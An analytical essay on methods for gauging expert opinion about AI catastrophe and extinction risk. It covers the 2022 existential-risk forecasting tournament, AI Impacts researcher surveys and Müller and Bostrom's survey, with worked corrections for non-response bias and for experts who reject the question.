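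The method suits measurable steps towards an AI catastrophe better than the catastrophe itself. An expert can give three quantiles for the number of days an AI system would save someone planning a cyberattack, and organisers can find similar quantities with known answers to test them on. Extinction is a single event, and good scores on cyberattack timings wouldn't show whose extinction estimate to believe. Even the measurable steps are hard to estimate, and Jackson and colleagues list the difficulty of getting well-calibrated estimates from specialists among the obstacles to one kind of AI risk model.

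### Performance weights and equal weights

Weighting experts by performance takes extra work, and statisticians have long disputed whether it gives better answers than weighting them equally. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reviewed 33 studies and found that performance weights beat equal weights on the seed questions in all but one. But this comparison tests the weights on the same questions that the analysts used to choose them.

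Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, left out one seed question at a time, set the weights from the others, and scored the pooled answer on the missing question. In this test, performance weights had no clear advantage. Cooke objected that the test is unfair to performance weights, because leaving out a question that an expert answered badly raises that expert's weight just when the method has to predict the answer to that question.

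Colson and Cooke tried to avoid this problem by setting the weights on 80% of the questions and scoring the result on the remaining 20%, over many different splits. Performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times if the two methods were equally good. Their calibration on the held-out questions was worse, but their answers were about twice as informative, and the overall score multiplies calibration by informativeness. Which method is better therefore depends on the use. A regulator who has to plan for the worst, for example, may prefer a wider range that is more likely to contain the true value.

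Performance weights probably help when an organiser has plenty of seed questions that closely resemble the real ones, as engineers often do. An AI panel with only ten loosely related seed questions has much less reason to use performance weights. One expert could get most of the weight by luck, and the pooled figure would then be little more than that expert's opinion.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

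The largest attempt to compare tested forecasters with subject experts on AI risk was a tournament that ran from June to October 2022. Its organisers, who included the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the economist Ezra Karger, brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had argued that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to this subject, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-term proxies for the distant future are hard to find. The new tournament was partly an experiment in overcoming these problems.

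The organisers recruited experts through research laboratories, university departments, organisations working on existential risk, and open advertisements. One advertisement, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asked applicants to first answer questions about their views on existential risk. Two independent analysts then assessed applicants' publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. They chose 12 specialists in biological risks, 12 in nuclear weapons, 9 in climate, 15 in long-run risks generally, and 32 in AI, who supplied the tournament's "expert" figures for AI.

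The superforecasters came from Tetlock's earlier tournaments, and the organisers approached many of them personally. At least one participant later complained online of being wrongly counted as a superforecaster.

The groups also differed socially. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has long treated AI risk as a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In the previous year, 44% of the experts and 11% of the superforecasters had spent more than 200 hours working directly on causes related to existential risk. Differences between the groups' forecasts could reflect their social circles as well as their knowledge, although the experts may have been worried about AI before they attended the meetups.

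Participants worked through four stages:

1. They made their first forecasts alone.
2. They joined teams of their own kind, experts with experts and superforecasters with superforecasters, and could revise their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged the teams so that the two groups could debate each other.
4. Each team saw another team's forecasts and reasons, and could revise again.

All participants answered the questions about extinction and catastrophe and some of 45 shorter-term questions. Together they wrote more than five million words of explanation, and they could win cash prizes for the explanations their teammates voted most useful.

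For the questions about 2100, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting one another's forecasts, on the theory that someone who can work out what other careful people will conclude must have understood the evidence and arguments. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, participants who were better at this gave lower estimates of every risk. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were. That would lower their scores whether or not they were right about AI, so the better predictors' lower estimates are weak evidence that the risk is low.

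The table shows median forecasts for the period up to 2100. Catastrophe means the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. In the rows for a specific threat, the experts are specialists in that threat.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Human extinction caused by nuclear weapons | 0.55% | 0.074% |
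| Human extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid | 0.004% | about 0.004% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |

The AI experts gave extinction from AI about eight times the probability that the superforecasters did. The two groups agreed on the risk from natural causes, where both could use the record of past asteroid impacts, so the experts weren't simply more pessimistic about everything. But people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war, so part of the disagreement may be about how fragile the world is.

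The experts and superforecasters disagreed less about when advanced AI would arrive. In an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger gave the median dates as 2046 for the experts and 2060 for the superforecasters. The groups disagreed far more about AI's effect on the economy. The experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, and the superforecasters gave 2 to 3%.

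Four months of argument changed little. The experts' median probability of extinction by AI fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. That halved the gap in percentage points, but the experts' median was still many times the superforecasters'. Karger warned against reading much into the shift, partly because participants had talked to one another and their forecasts were no longer independent.

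Karger and colleagues suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed their beliefs, and did so more freely on distant questions, where they would never be proved wrong. The most worried participants made extreme forecasts about the long run but not about the short run, which fits that explanation. The format may also have contributed. Participants who commented on the announcement complained about slow feedback and about knowing their teammates only by anonymous usernames. But a smaller follow-up in 2023, with longer and closer debate, barely narrowed the disagreement between the two sides.

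### What the forecasters got wrong

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares them with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, giving low probabilities to the outcomes that occurred.

| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
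|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes and the experts 600,000.

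Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be chance. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have placed them near the 3rd percentile of the tournament. But individual participants did not beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change, or one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, far more than the difference between the two groups, but still not enough to beat the trend rule.

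The institute also found that accurate forecasters did not hold different views on long-run risk. It divided participants into quarters by short-run accuracy and compared their median risk estimates for 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Using these scores to decide whose long-run forecasts to count would have made the panel smaller without much changing its opinion of the risk.

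That doesn't prove that forecasting skill is useless for long-run questions. Many of the 38 questions were about subjects unrelated or barely related to AI, such as hydrogen or nuclear weapons. Even on AI, Karger found that the tournament's short-run forecasts hardly differed between the third of participants who were most worried about AI and the third who were least worried. If both groups expect the same benchmark scores next year, the actual scores can't show which group is right about 2100.

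More questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that human-level AI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. The groups clearly disagree, but the question tests their forecasts of when such AI will arrive, not whether it will be dangerous.

### Why a good score may not carry over

Superforecasters showed their accuracy on questions that resolved within about two years, many of them about elections, protests and prices. A forecaster can estimate a government's chance of losing a confidence vote by starting with how often governments have lost them before, but there are no comparable past cases for estimating the risks from machines more intelligent than humans.

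Another problem is that forecasting skill may not extend to very small probabilities. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that most evidence about good forecasting comes from questions where the true chance lies between 20% and 80%. Someone can be excellent in that range and have no idea how to choose between 1% and one in a million. Ordinary scores would hardly reveal this weakness, for the reason Narayanan and Kapoor gave in their calculation about rare events.

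An experiment with the public shows how large the errors could be. The organisers asked several hundred people online how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2%. After the same people saw a list of rare events with known probabilities, their median answer fell to one in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. In later work, the organisers removed the rarest events from the list, and some respondents chose the lowest probability still on it. These respondents may have used the number to mean "very unlikely" rather than as an estimate.

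By the time of the interview, the team hadn't tried this on experts or superforecasters. An institute employee, commenting on the announcement in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on them because many experts had settled views and superforecasters were used to probabilities. That seems likely, but even a hundredth of the effect on the public would matter more than the eightfold gap between the two groups.

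Organisers can at least test people on small probabilities that are known. In the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that a person in the US dies from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning was about one in 300,000, she revised it to one in 70,000, close to the true figure of roughly one in 50,000. A panel could answer 20 such questions in half an hour. The results would show who has a sense of scale for rare events and whether a list of reference probabilities helps, but not who understands AI.

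### Track record or domain knowledge

One reason to trust superforecasters is their forecasting record, which AI experts as a group lack. They have forecast more accurately than specialists before, including professionals with access to secret information. They also have fewer reasons to want a particular answer, since most of them don't work on AI or its dangers. AI researchers, meanwhile, are specialists in only part of the question, because extinction by AI would also depend on how governments and armies respond.

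Those who would rather trust AI experts reply that a forecasting record from ordinary times may not help much when a technology changes quickly. Most people learn something about elections and wars from the news, but far fewer understood in 2022 how quickly language models were improving. One superforecaster in the tournament wrote afterwards that many of the others suspected the recent progress was the kind of hype that had led to disappointment before.

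The results on AI so far favour the experts, who gave the four outcomes in the table between two and four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. A single surprise, that language models improved faster than expected, probably explains most of each result. Counted as one test, the four results favour the experts as forecasters of AI progress by perhaps three to one. If they were independent tests, they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1.

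The climate results suggest a further reason for caution. Experts on both AI and climate technology expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. The experts were more accurate on AI, where progress was fast, but less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture, where it was slow. People may choose a field because they expect it to do well, and they will then look like good forecasters whenever it does.

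Both groups underestimated AI progress in 2022, and this shared mistake may matter more than the difference between them. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, which defined catastrophe in nearly the same way as the 2022 tournament, the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and at 10% if it is rapid. If faster progress does raise the risk this much, people who underestimated progress in 2022 probably also gave risk estimates that were too low by their own reasoning. This inference is tentative because accuracy and worry were not correlated.

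Superforecasters do not always give lower estimates than experts. In the same survey, their median chance of an AI-driven event killing at least 50 people or costing $100 billion by 2050 was 70%, compared with 62% for the experts. Forecasters can extrapolate to such an event from similar accidents and cyberattacks that have already happened. The large gap in 2022 was on unprecedented outcomes, where superforecasters' usual methods help least.

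Neither group has shown that its extinction forecasts should replace the other's, and Karger points out that the true risk may not even lie between them. He suggests evaluating any decision with both figures. If a safety measure is justified at both 0.38% and 3%, nobody needs to settle which group is right. If it is justified only at 3%, the decision depends on a judgement that no existing test can check, and whoever makes it should say so.

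Organisers who have room for both groups should recruit them and give everyone the same test, including questions about AI trends and known rare events. They can use the scores to weight answers to survey questions that resemble the test questions. For questions about extinction, it is safer to keep the low scorers and publish the median with and without them.

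## Measuring and correcting for people who do not answer

In a mass survey on AI risk, most of the people on the list never reply, and the result could have been quite different if they had. Organisers can test, weight and split only the answers they receive, but they can work out how much the missing ones could matter and look for signs of bias. With some money, they can also persuade a few more people to reply.

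### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed authors at leading AI venues four times since 2016. Its best-known finding is that the median researcher gives at least a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction or something similarly bad.

According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the team behind the 2023 survey wrote individually to about 20,000 people, all the recent authors at five conferences and one journal whose contact details it could find. The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. The team announced the survey in advance, paid respondents $50 and sent many reminders. The survey received 2,778 responses, for a reported response rate of 15%.

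The team ran its next survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The 2024 figures below come from an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

| | October 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Invitations | about 20,000 | 19,874 |
| People who replied | 2,778 | 2,052 |
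| People in the analysis | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Response rate | 15% | 10% |
| Median probability of extinction or similar | 5% | 10% |

In the last row, "similar" means an equally permanent and severe loss of human power. In 2024 the mean answer was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. The analysis excludes 472 people the team invited by mistake.

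These response rates are not unusual. AI Impacts cites an analysis of 199 surveys with a median response rate of 26%, which predicted about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. (It also contrasts its own 15% with 4% for O'Donovan and colleagues, but that counts only the answers they analysed, and 7.6% of their invitees started the survey.)

A low response rate biases a survey only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. A survey with a 60% response rate could be badly wrong if most of the other 40% shared a view that was uncommon among those who replied.

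### The charge that worried researchers answer more often

After the 2023 results made headlines in January 2024, Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections from researchers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions but declined to answer because he thought many took an "AI-doomer" perspective. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, did not reply because she generally ignores emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspected that surveys like this attract junior people, who get less email, and people keen to make their voices heard. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but later regretted it because he thought the survey encouraged baseless speculation about extinction.

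The article also points out that AI Impacts got some of its money from funders who promote effective altruism. This could affect who replies if researchers recognise the organisers and take part or decline for that reason.

The three critics' objections have different implications for the result. Dietterich stayed away because of his views on the subject, much as Hubert Dreyfus did when Müller and Bostrom wrote to him. If many others did the same, the respondents would be more worried than researchers as a whole. Mitchell's absence would cause bias only if busy or senior researchers see the risk differently from others. Van Erven did answer, so his complaint is about the questions rather than non-response. A journalist could find a few critics among 20,000 researchers even if refusals like Dietterich's were rare.

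Sarma and colleagues warn that expert surveys may also over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential. Non-response could contribute to this, since a person who expects AI to change everything has more reason to spend a quarter of an hour answering questions about its future than one who expects little. But the optimists might foresee great benefits, great dangers or both, so it isn't clear whether over-representing them would raise or lower a risk estimate.

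### Testing the replies

AI Impacts replies that people rarely abandon the survey. In 2023, 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the last page. The team divided respondents at random among three versions of the extinction question, and 95% of them answered one, though some critics thought that only a few hundred people had. Even if the people who left or skipped the question were exactly the least concerned, the true median would lie at about the sample's 45th percentile, which was still 5%.

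This convincingly answers the charge of item non-response. AI Impacts also takes it as evidence about unit non-response, arguing that if many people had declined the survey to avoid questions about extinction, more respondents would have quit on reaching them. That inference is weaker, because respondents who reached those questions had already put in some effort and might have lost $50 by leaving.

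The 95% completion rate also excludes people who, like Dietterich, looked at the questions and left without answering any. AI Impacts puts these at around 15% of everyone who looked, or roughly 490 people. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the question. If 40% of respondents were "concerned" in this sense and none of the 490 were, including the 490 would lower the share to 34%. But more than 16,000 other people never looked at the questions, and the completion rate provides no direct evidence about them.

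AI Impacts also points out that the invitation does not mention risk. This does address unit non-response, because people can't accept or decline based on questions they don't expect. But they might still guess the topic from the organisers' names, the logos or the links to earlier surveys. In 2022 the team tried invitations with different combinations of logos, including those of Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about AI. Each combination got a response rate of 8 or 9%, though Grace says this was not a careful experiment. Similar response rates also don't prove that the same kinds of people replied, since a logo could attract some worried researchers and put off as many sceptics.

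The vague invitation probably worked less well in December 2024. By then, newspapers had reported that the previous survey found a 5% chance of human extinction, and the team was inviting authors from the same six venues. Invitees who had missed the news would still see that the survey was about the future of AI, which interests some researchers much more than others.

AI Impacts' best argument is that the median probability of extinction or similar was also 5% among respondents who had given "very little" or "a little" thought to the social impacts of machines smarter than humans. These people are unlikely to have taken part because they feared AI, so the check addresses unit non-response caused by existing concern, and it shows that enthusiasts did not produce the 5% median. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had given the subject "a great deal" of thought. If all of them were concerned,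 removing them would lower the concerned share from 40% to 33%.

Two groups with the same median can still differ. People tend to give round numbers, so the median could be 5% both in a group where 30% answer 10% or more and in one where 49% do. A larger problem is that the check excludes the sceptics most likely to be missing. Researchers who have studied the arguments about AI catastrophe and dismissed them have thought a lot about the subject, so if hundreds of them refuse to take part, the answers of people who have hardly thought about it stay the same.

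In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who declined to take part a link where they could explain why. Only 12 responded. Two mentioned not wanting to encourage campaigns to slow AI down, or attention to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems". Grace says that opinion might account for something like 10% of non-respondents, though she thinks this unlikely, and that the effect would be small even then. She is right about the size of the effect if that 10% were unconcerned people who refused because of their views and the rest resembled the respondents, since the concerned share would fall from 40% to 37%. But 12 replies are too few to establish the 10% figure, and critics would not accept that the other non-respondents resembled the respondents.

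### What demographic checks can find

Organisers can look up some facts about people who never reply. For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts checked the available demographic details of a large number of non-respondents. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that most groups responded at similar rates. The two main exceptions were women, who responded at about 66% of the overall rate, and people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates, who responded at 84% of it.

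The women who replied expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, so a survey with too few women might slightly overstate concern. But only about one in ten of the people invited were women. If 30% of women and 40% of men were concerned, for example, correcting the gender balance would lower the overall share by only 0.3 percentage points.

The imbalance for Asia has the opposite effect, because respondents who had studied there gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment and expected human-level AI sooner. More replies from this group would have raised the survey's risk estimate. AI Impacts points out that this is the reverse of what its critics allege.

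Demographic checks cannot show whether people concerned about AI risk respond more often than others of the same sex and background. Suppose 25% of men and 25% of women are concerned, and concerned people of both sexes are twice as likely to reply as everyone else. Men and women would then respond at the same rate, so comparing them would reveal no bias, even though 40% of respondents would be concerned. Detecting this bias requires some evidence of what non-respondents think.

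Some of the people who do not answer may have made their views on AI risk public. In 2023, many researchers signed open letters warning about advanced AI. Organisers could match those signatures to their invitation list and compare the response rates of signatories and everyone else. If 30% of signatories replied and only 15% of the others did, that would be direct evidence that concern affects response. Organisers could do the same for people who have publicly dismissed the risk. Most researchers have done neither, so the method would give only a rough idea of how concern affects response among them.

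### How far the missing answers could move the result

Readers can still calculate the effect of any bias they consider plausible. Let s be the share of respondents who are concerned, and suppose concerned people respond r times as often as others. Each unconcerned respondent then stands for r times as many invited people as each concerned respondent does, so

true share = s / (s + (1 − s)r).

If 40% of respondents are concerned, the true share is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.6r), where r is the response rate of concerned people divided by that of everyone else. The true share is 31% if r is 1.5 and 25% if r is 2. With an overall response rate of 15%, r = 2 would mean that 24% of concerned people and 12% of the others replied.

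The median needs a similar adjustment. Suppose there are 100 respondents, 50 on each side of the sample median, and people above that median respond twice as often as people below it. Each of the 50 lower answers then has to count double, which gives a total weight of 150, with 100 below the median and 50 above. The population median is where the running total from the lowest answer reaches 75, which happens after 37.5 answers, at the sample's 37.5th percentile. In general, if people above the sample median respond r times as often as people below it, and r is at least 1, the population median lies at the fraction (r + 1)/(4r) of the sample.

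The table applies both calculations. In the last column, r compares people above the sample median with people below it.

| r | True share if 40% of respondents are concerned | True share if 51% are, as in 2024 | Where the population median lies in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 57% | 68% | 62.5th percentile |
| 1 | 40% | 51% | 50th percentile |
| 1.5 | 31% | 41% | 41.7th percentile |
| 2 | 25% | 34% | 37.5th percentile |
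| 3 | 18% | 26% | 33.3rd percentile |

AI Impacts reported that the 45th percentile was still 5%, which covers values of r up to 1.25. If AI Impacts published the lower percentiles next to the median, readers could choose a larger r and look up the result.

The 2024 median of 10% is more easily changed. Only 51% of respondents gave 10% or more, so an r of 1.05 would mean that fewer than half of the people invited held that view. The median would then drop to a lower answer, perhaps 5%, since few people choose the numbers in between. The apparent doubling of the median from 2023 to 2024 could therefore reflect a small change in who answered or what they thought.

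A comparison between years can still be valid when some people do not answer. The odds of concern in the sample (concerned respondents divided by unconcerned ones) are r times the odds in the population, where r is the response rate of concerned people divided by that of unconcerned people. If r stays the same from one survey to the next, both odds change by the same factor. Suppose the concerned share of respondents rose from 40% in 2023 to 51% in 2024. If nobody had changed their mind, r would have to be 1.56 times as high in the second survey. That would be a large increase between two surveys with such similar methods, so researchers probably did become more concerned. But the response rate fell by a third, and r may have changed.

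Surveys by different organisers are harder to compare. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 34% of respondents said they would be most optimistic if AI development were slower, and 34% if it were faster. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports on a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop frontier development. Opinion may have shifted in two years, but the surveys could also differ in wording or in who chose to answer.

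Without assumptions about how non-respondents would have answered, we can only calculate the widest possible range for the share of invitees who are concerned. If 15% of invitees respond and 40% of respondents are concerned, the concerned respondents make up 6% of everyone invited. The true share is then 6% if none of the non-respondents are concerned and 91% if all of them are. For the 2024 survey, the equivalent range is 5% to 95%.

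The ends of these ranges aren't believable. For the true share in 2023 to be below 10%, concerned people would have had to respond more than six times as often as others, at rates of about 60% and 10%, which is hard to imagine when the invitation doesn't mention risk. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, an illustrated summary of the 2023 results, thought that the 15% response rate did not seriously undermine the main conclusions. That seems right for the conclusion that concern is common among AI researchers, but the survey is much weaker evidence on whether a quarter or half of the field is concerned.

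### Müller and Bostrom's follow-up

Müller and Bostrom tried to find out directly what non-respondents thought. Their survey of 2012 and 2013 went to 549 people in four groups, and 170 replied. The invitation to the most-cited researchers asked them to respond "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided". Müller and Bostrom still worried that people who doubted human-level AI would not reply.

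They therefore picked 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI and 17 from a list of the 100 most-cited AI authors. They sent each one a personal email urging them to answer and explaining that this would help in understanding bias. Three people answered, one from the conference and two from the list.

*Future progress in artificial intelligence* compares these three people's predictions of when human-level AI would arrive with those of earlier respondents from the same groups. The conference participant expected it earlier than the group's mean but later than its median. The two cited authors expected it earlier than both their group's mean and median. Müller and Bostrom said they found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected a later arrival, but admitted that the sample was too small for a confident judgement.

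The comparison with the mean is even weaker than it looks, because a few respondents gave dates centuries away, which pulled the means far above the medians. Among the most-cited authors, for example, the median date for a 50% chance was 2050 and the mean was 2072. Most people in such a group give dates earlier than its mean, so a non-respondent who does the same is not unusual.

The follow-up left three answers from non-respondents, one later than the respondents' median and two earlier. If non-respondents had the same opinions as respondents, a two-to-one split in either direction would be the usual result. But if 80% of non-respondents expected a later date than the median, three chosen at random would still include at least two with earlier dates about 10% of the time, so the follow-up can't rule out even a large difference between the groups.

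The three who answered weren't a random sample, because the other 25 people pressed still refused. People who agree after a polite email may be more like the original respondents than those who ignore it or, like Dreyfus, object to the whole exercise. Müller and Bostrom also reported the comparison only for dates, so it doesn't show whether non-respondents saw less risk. The organisers were right to choose at random whom to press, but they needed far more answers.

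### Reweighting the answers

LEAP's organisers used reweighting, which weights each group by its share of the invitation list rather than its share of the replies. Müller and Bostrom did not do this, but their published figures can be used to illustrate the method. The last column below gives each group's mean probability that the long-run effect of human-level AI would be "extremely bad", which the survey defined as an existential catastrophe.

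| Group | Invited | Replied | Response rate | Mean probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 72 | 65% | 24% |
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 49% | 18% |
| 100 most-cited authors | 100 | 29 | 29% | 8% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 250 | 26 | 10% | 6% |

The groups with the highest response rates were also the most worried. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences, so those participants knew who was writing to them, which probably made them more likely to reply.

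Weighting the four group means by the number of replies from each group gives an overall probability of 17% (the paper reports 18%). Weighting them by the number of people invited from each group gives 12%. Unequal response rates between the groups therefore raised the overall figure by about five percentage points.

After the correction, each Greek respondent stands for nearly ten invited people, while each participant from the conferences on general intelligence stands for only one and a half. Because so much depends on 26 answers, the 170 replies are about as precise as 97 equally weighted ones. The correction also gives members of one national association 46% of the weight only because the association was large. Reweighting also cannot add people the list left out. Portfolio notes, for example, that the 2024 AI Impacts survey probably under-represents researchers at frontier AI companies.

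Reweighting works only if the people who replied in each group resemble those who did not. This is more plausible when the groups reflect people's opinions as well as their backgrounds. For AI researchers, organisers could group people by whether they have written on AI safety or signed a public statement about it. Groups based only on sex and country would leave most of the suspected bias in place.

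### Comparing early and late replies

Organisers can also compare people who answer at once with people who answer only after several reminders. The late group would not have answered without the reminders, so their opinions may indicate what the remaining non-respondents think. The comparison takes almost no extra work, because survey software normally records when each answer arrives.

AI Impacts should have enough late replies to compare with early ones. Its 2022 invitations initially got response rates of 8 or 9%, and it says it gets about 17% after multiple reminders. Without the reminders, it would therefore have missed about half of its respondents.

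These invented figures show how the calculation works for a survey with a 15% response rate.

| When people replied | Share of everyone invited | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| After the first invitation | 8% | 45% |
| After the first reminder | 4% | 36% |
| After the last reminder | 3% | 32% |
| All respondents | 15% | 40% |

People who replied after more reminders were less concerned, which suggests that those who never replied are less concerned still. If 32% of them were concerned, as in the last group to reply, the share for everyone invited would be 33%. If the decline continued and only 25% of them were concerned, the overall share would be 27%.

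Finding that late respondents answer much as early ones do would be only mildly reassuring, because reminders bring in busy people more easily than people who object to the survey. Some people reply late because of travel or a deadline, and they may have nothing in common with someone who deletes every message because they think the survey is propaganda.

### Paying a random sample of non-respondents to answer

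The strongest remedy is to follow up with non-respondents, as Müller and Bostrom attempted, but with more people and much more persuasion. After the main survey closes, organisers draw a random sample of these people and put their remaining money and effort into getting them to answer. They might offer each person $500, telephone them, ask a colleague to vouch for the study and cut the questionnaire to a few minutes.

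If R is the response rate of the main survey, p₁ the concerned share among its respondents and p₂ the concerned share among non-respondents, then

true share = R × p₁ + (1 − R) × p₂.

The follow-up estimates p₂, the share of non-respondents who are concerned. Suppose the main survey has a 15% response rate and 40% of its respondents are concerned. The organisers follow up 200 randomly chosen non-respondents. Of the 120 who answer, 30 (25%) are concerned. If those 120 are typical of all non-respondents, the true share is 0.15 × 40% + 0.85 × 25%, or about 27%. Because the follow-up sample is only 120 people, this estimate has a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way.

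The 80 people who still refuse may differ from those who answered, but they now affect the estimate much less. p₂ is 15% if none of them are concerned and 55% if all of them are, so the true share lies between 19% and 53%, before allowing for chance. This range is still wide, but it is far narrower than the 6% to 91% from the main survey alone, and it needs no assumption about why people refuse.

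At $500 per answer, the follow-up would cost $60,000. This would be a large extra expense, since AI Impacts mentions spending of about $100,000 on payments to reduce non-response bias. Organisers with a fixed budget could pay for it by inviting fewer people to the main survey. Halving the 2,778 answers would widen the margin of error from about two percentage points to about three, a small increase compared with the possible bias.

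AI Impacts suggests a simpler method of paying some respondents much more than $50 and estimating the effect. Organisers would choose at random who gets the larger offer and compare the two groups. If the larger payment doubles the response rate and the share of concerned respondents falls from 40% to 30%, interest in the topic was probably inflating the original figure. If the share hardly changes, the people who need more money to answer think much like those who answer for $50.

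Some people will refuse to take part, however much they are paid, because they object to the questions. Organisers can email them a single question that even a critic as firm as Dreyfus might answer. For example, they could ask whether the person would put the chance of an AI catastrophe above or below 10%, with "I reject the question" as a third choice.

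## Views lost through exclusion, refusal or lack of an invitation

A critic who ticks "I reject the question" gives an answer that the organisers cannot average with other respondents' percentages. The critic's view is then missing from the average because the critic refused to give a number, and this needs different remedies from cases where organisers leave critics off the panel.

When an expert refuses, leaves or fails a conflict-of-interest check, organisers know who it was, so they can ask for reasons, keep the expert's earlier answers or offer a different role. But they have no list of the experts they never thought of inviting, and treating the existing panel better won't bring those people in.

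### Why a refusal is not a zero

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who wrote *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), refused to answer Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire because he thought any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided.

For the survey's question about harm, respondents had to assume that human-level AI would exist at some point and divide 100% among five outcomes from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". Recording Dreyfus's refusal as 0% for "extremely bad" would therefore imply that he thought such AI would be safe, which he never said. A zero could be even more misleading for other people who refuse, since someone who thinks nobody can put a number on extinction may still be very worried about it.

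Leaving the answer out as a missing value is also wrong, because averaging the remaining answers assumes the person would have answered much like everyone else. That may be reasonable for someone who ran out of time, but Dreyfus gave reasons to think his answer would have been different.

In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 51% of AI researchers agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable and 24% disagreed. About 5% of those who thought it inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. Hype was the main worry for 2% of the first group and 10% of the second. Denying that AGI is inevitable is a milder position than Dreyfus's, and the survey did not define the term, but the gaps suggest that people with such doubts would answer differently from others.

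Müller and Bostrom did let respondents reject part of the premise. When asked for the year by which human-level AI would be 90% likely, 28 of the 170 ticked "never", and *Future progress in artificial intelligence* leaves them out of its averages. The median of the other answers was 2075. Counting "never" as later than any date would move the median to about the 60th percentile of the dated answers, so 2075 is probably too early as a summary of the whole group. (Some of the 28 may only have meant that they would never be 90% sure.)

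Ratings can also hide experts' doubts about a question. Saeri and colleagues asked experts in the MIT Delphi study to rate harm to AI systems themselves. The severity scale had no category for this harm, so the team told the experts to adapt the column on human and civil rights. Several experts explained that their ratings reflected uncertainty about the framing. The team therefore left this risk out of its main charts and warned readers that the low ratings didn't mean it was unimportant. But the headline finding that all 24 risks had more than a 5% chance of catastrophe still includes it.

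### Letting people reject the question

Müller and Bostrom expected some resistance and coined the term "high-level machine intelligence" to avoid phrases associated with a particular camp. They defined it as AI that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical human. One expert wrote back that they could not say what a "typical human" was, but eventually agreed to answer. Organisers can't have that conversation with thousands of people, but an online form can offer "I reject the question" and respond to the reason:

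- If the person thinks the event is impossible, the form asks whether to record 0%.
- If they find the question too vague, it offers a more concrete version, such as the chance that AI causes a billion deaths within five years.
- If they think nobody can justify a number, it asks whether they consider the event more or less likely than a nuclear war this century, with "can't say" as an option.
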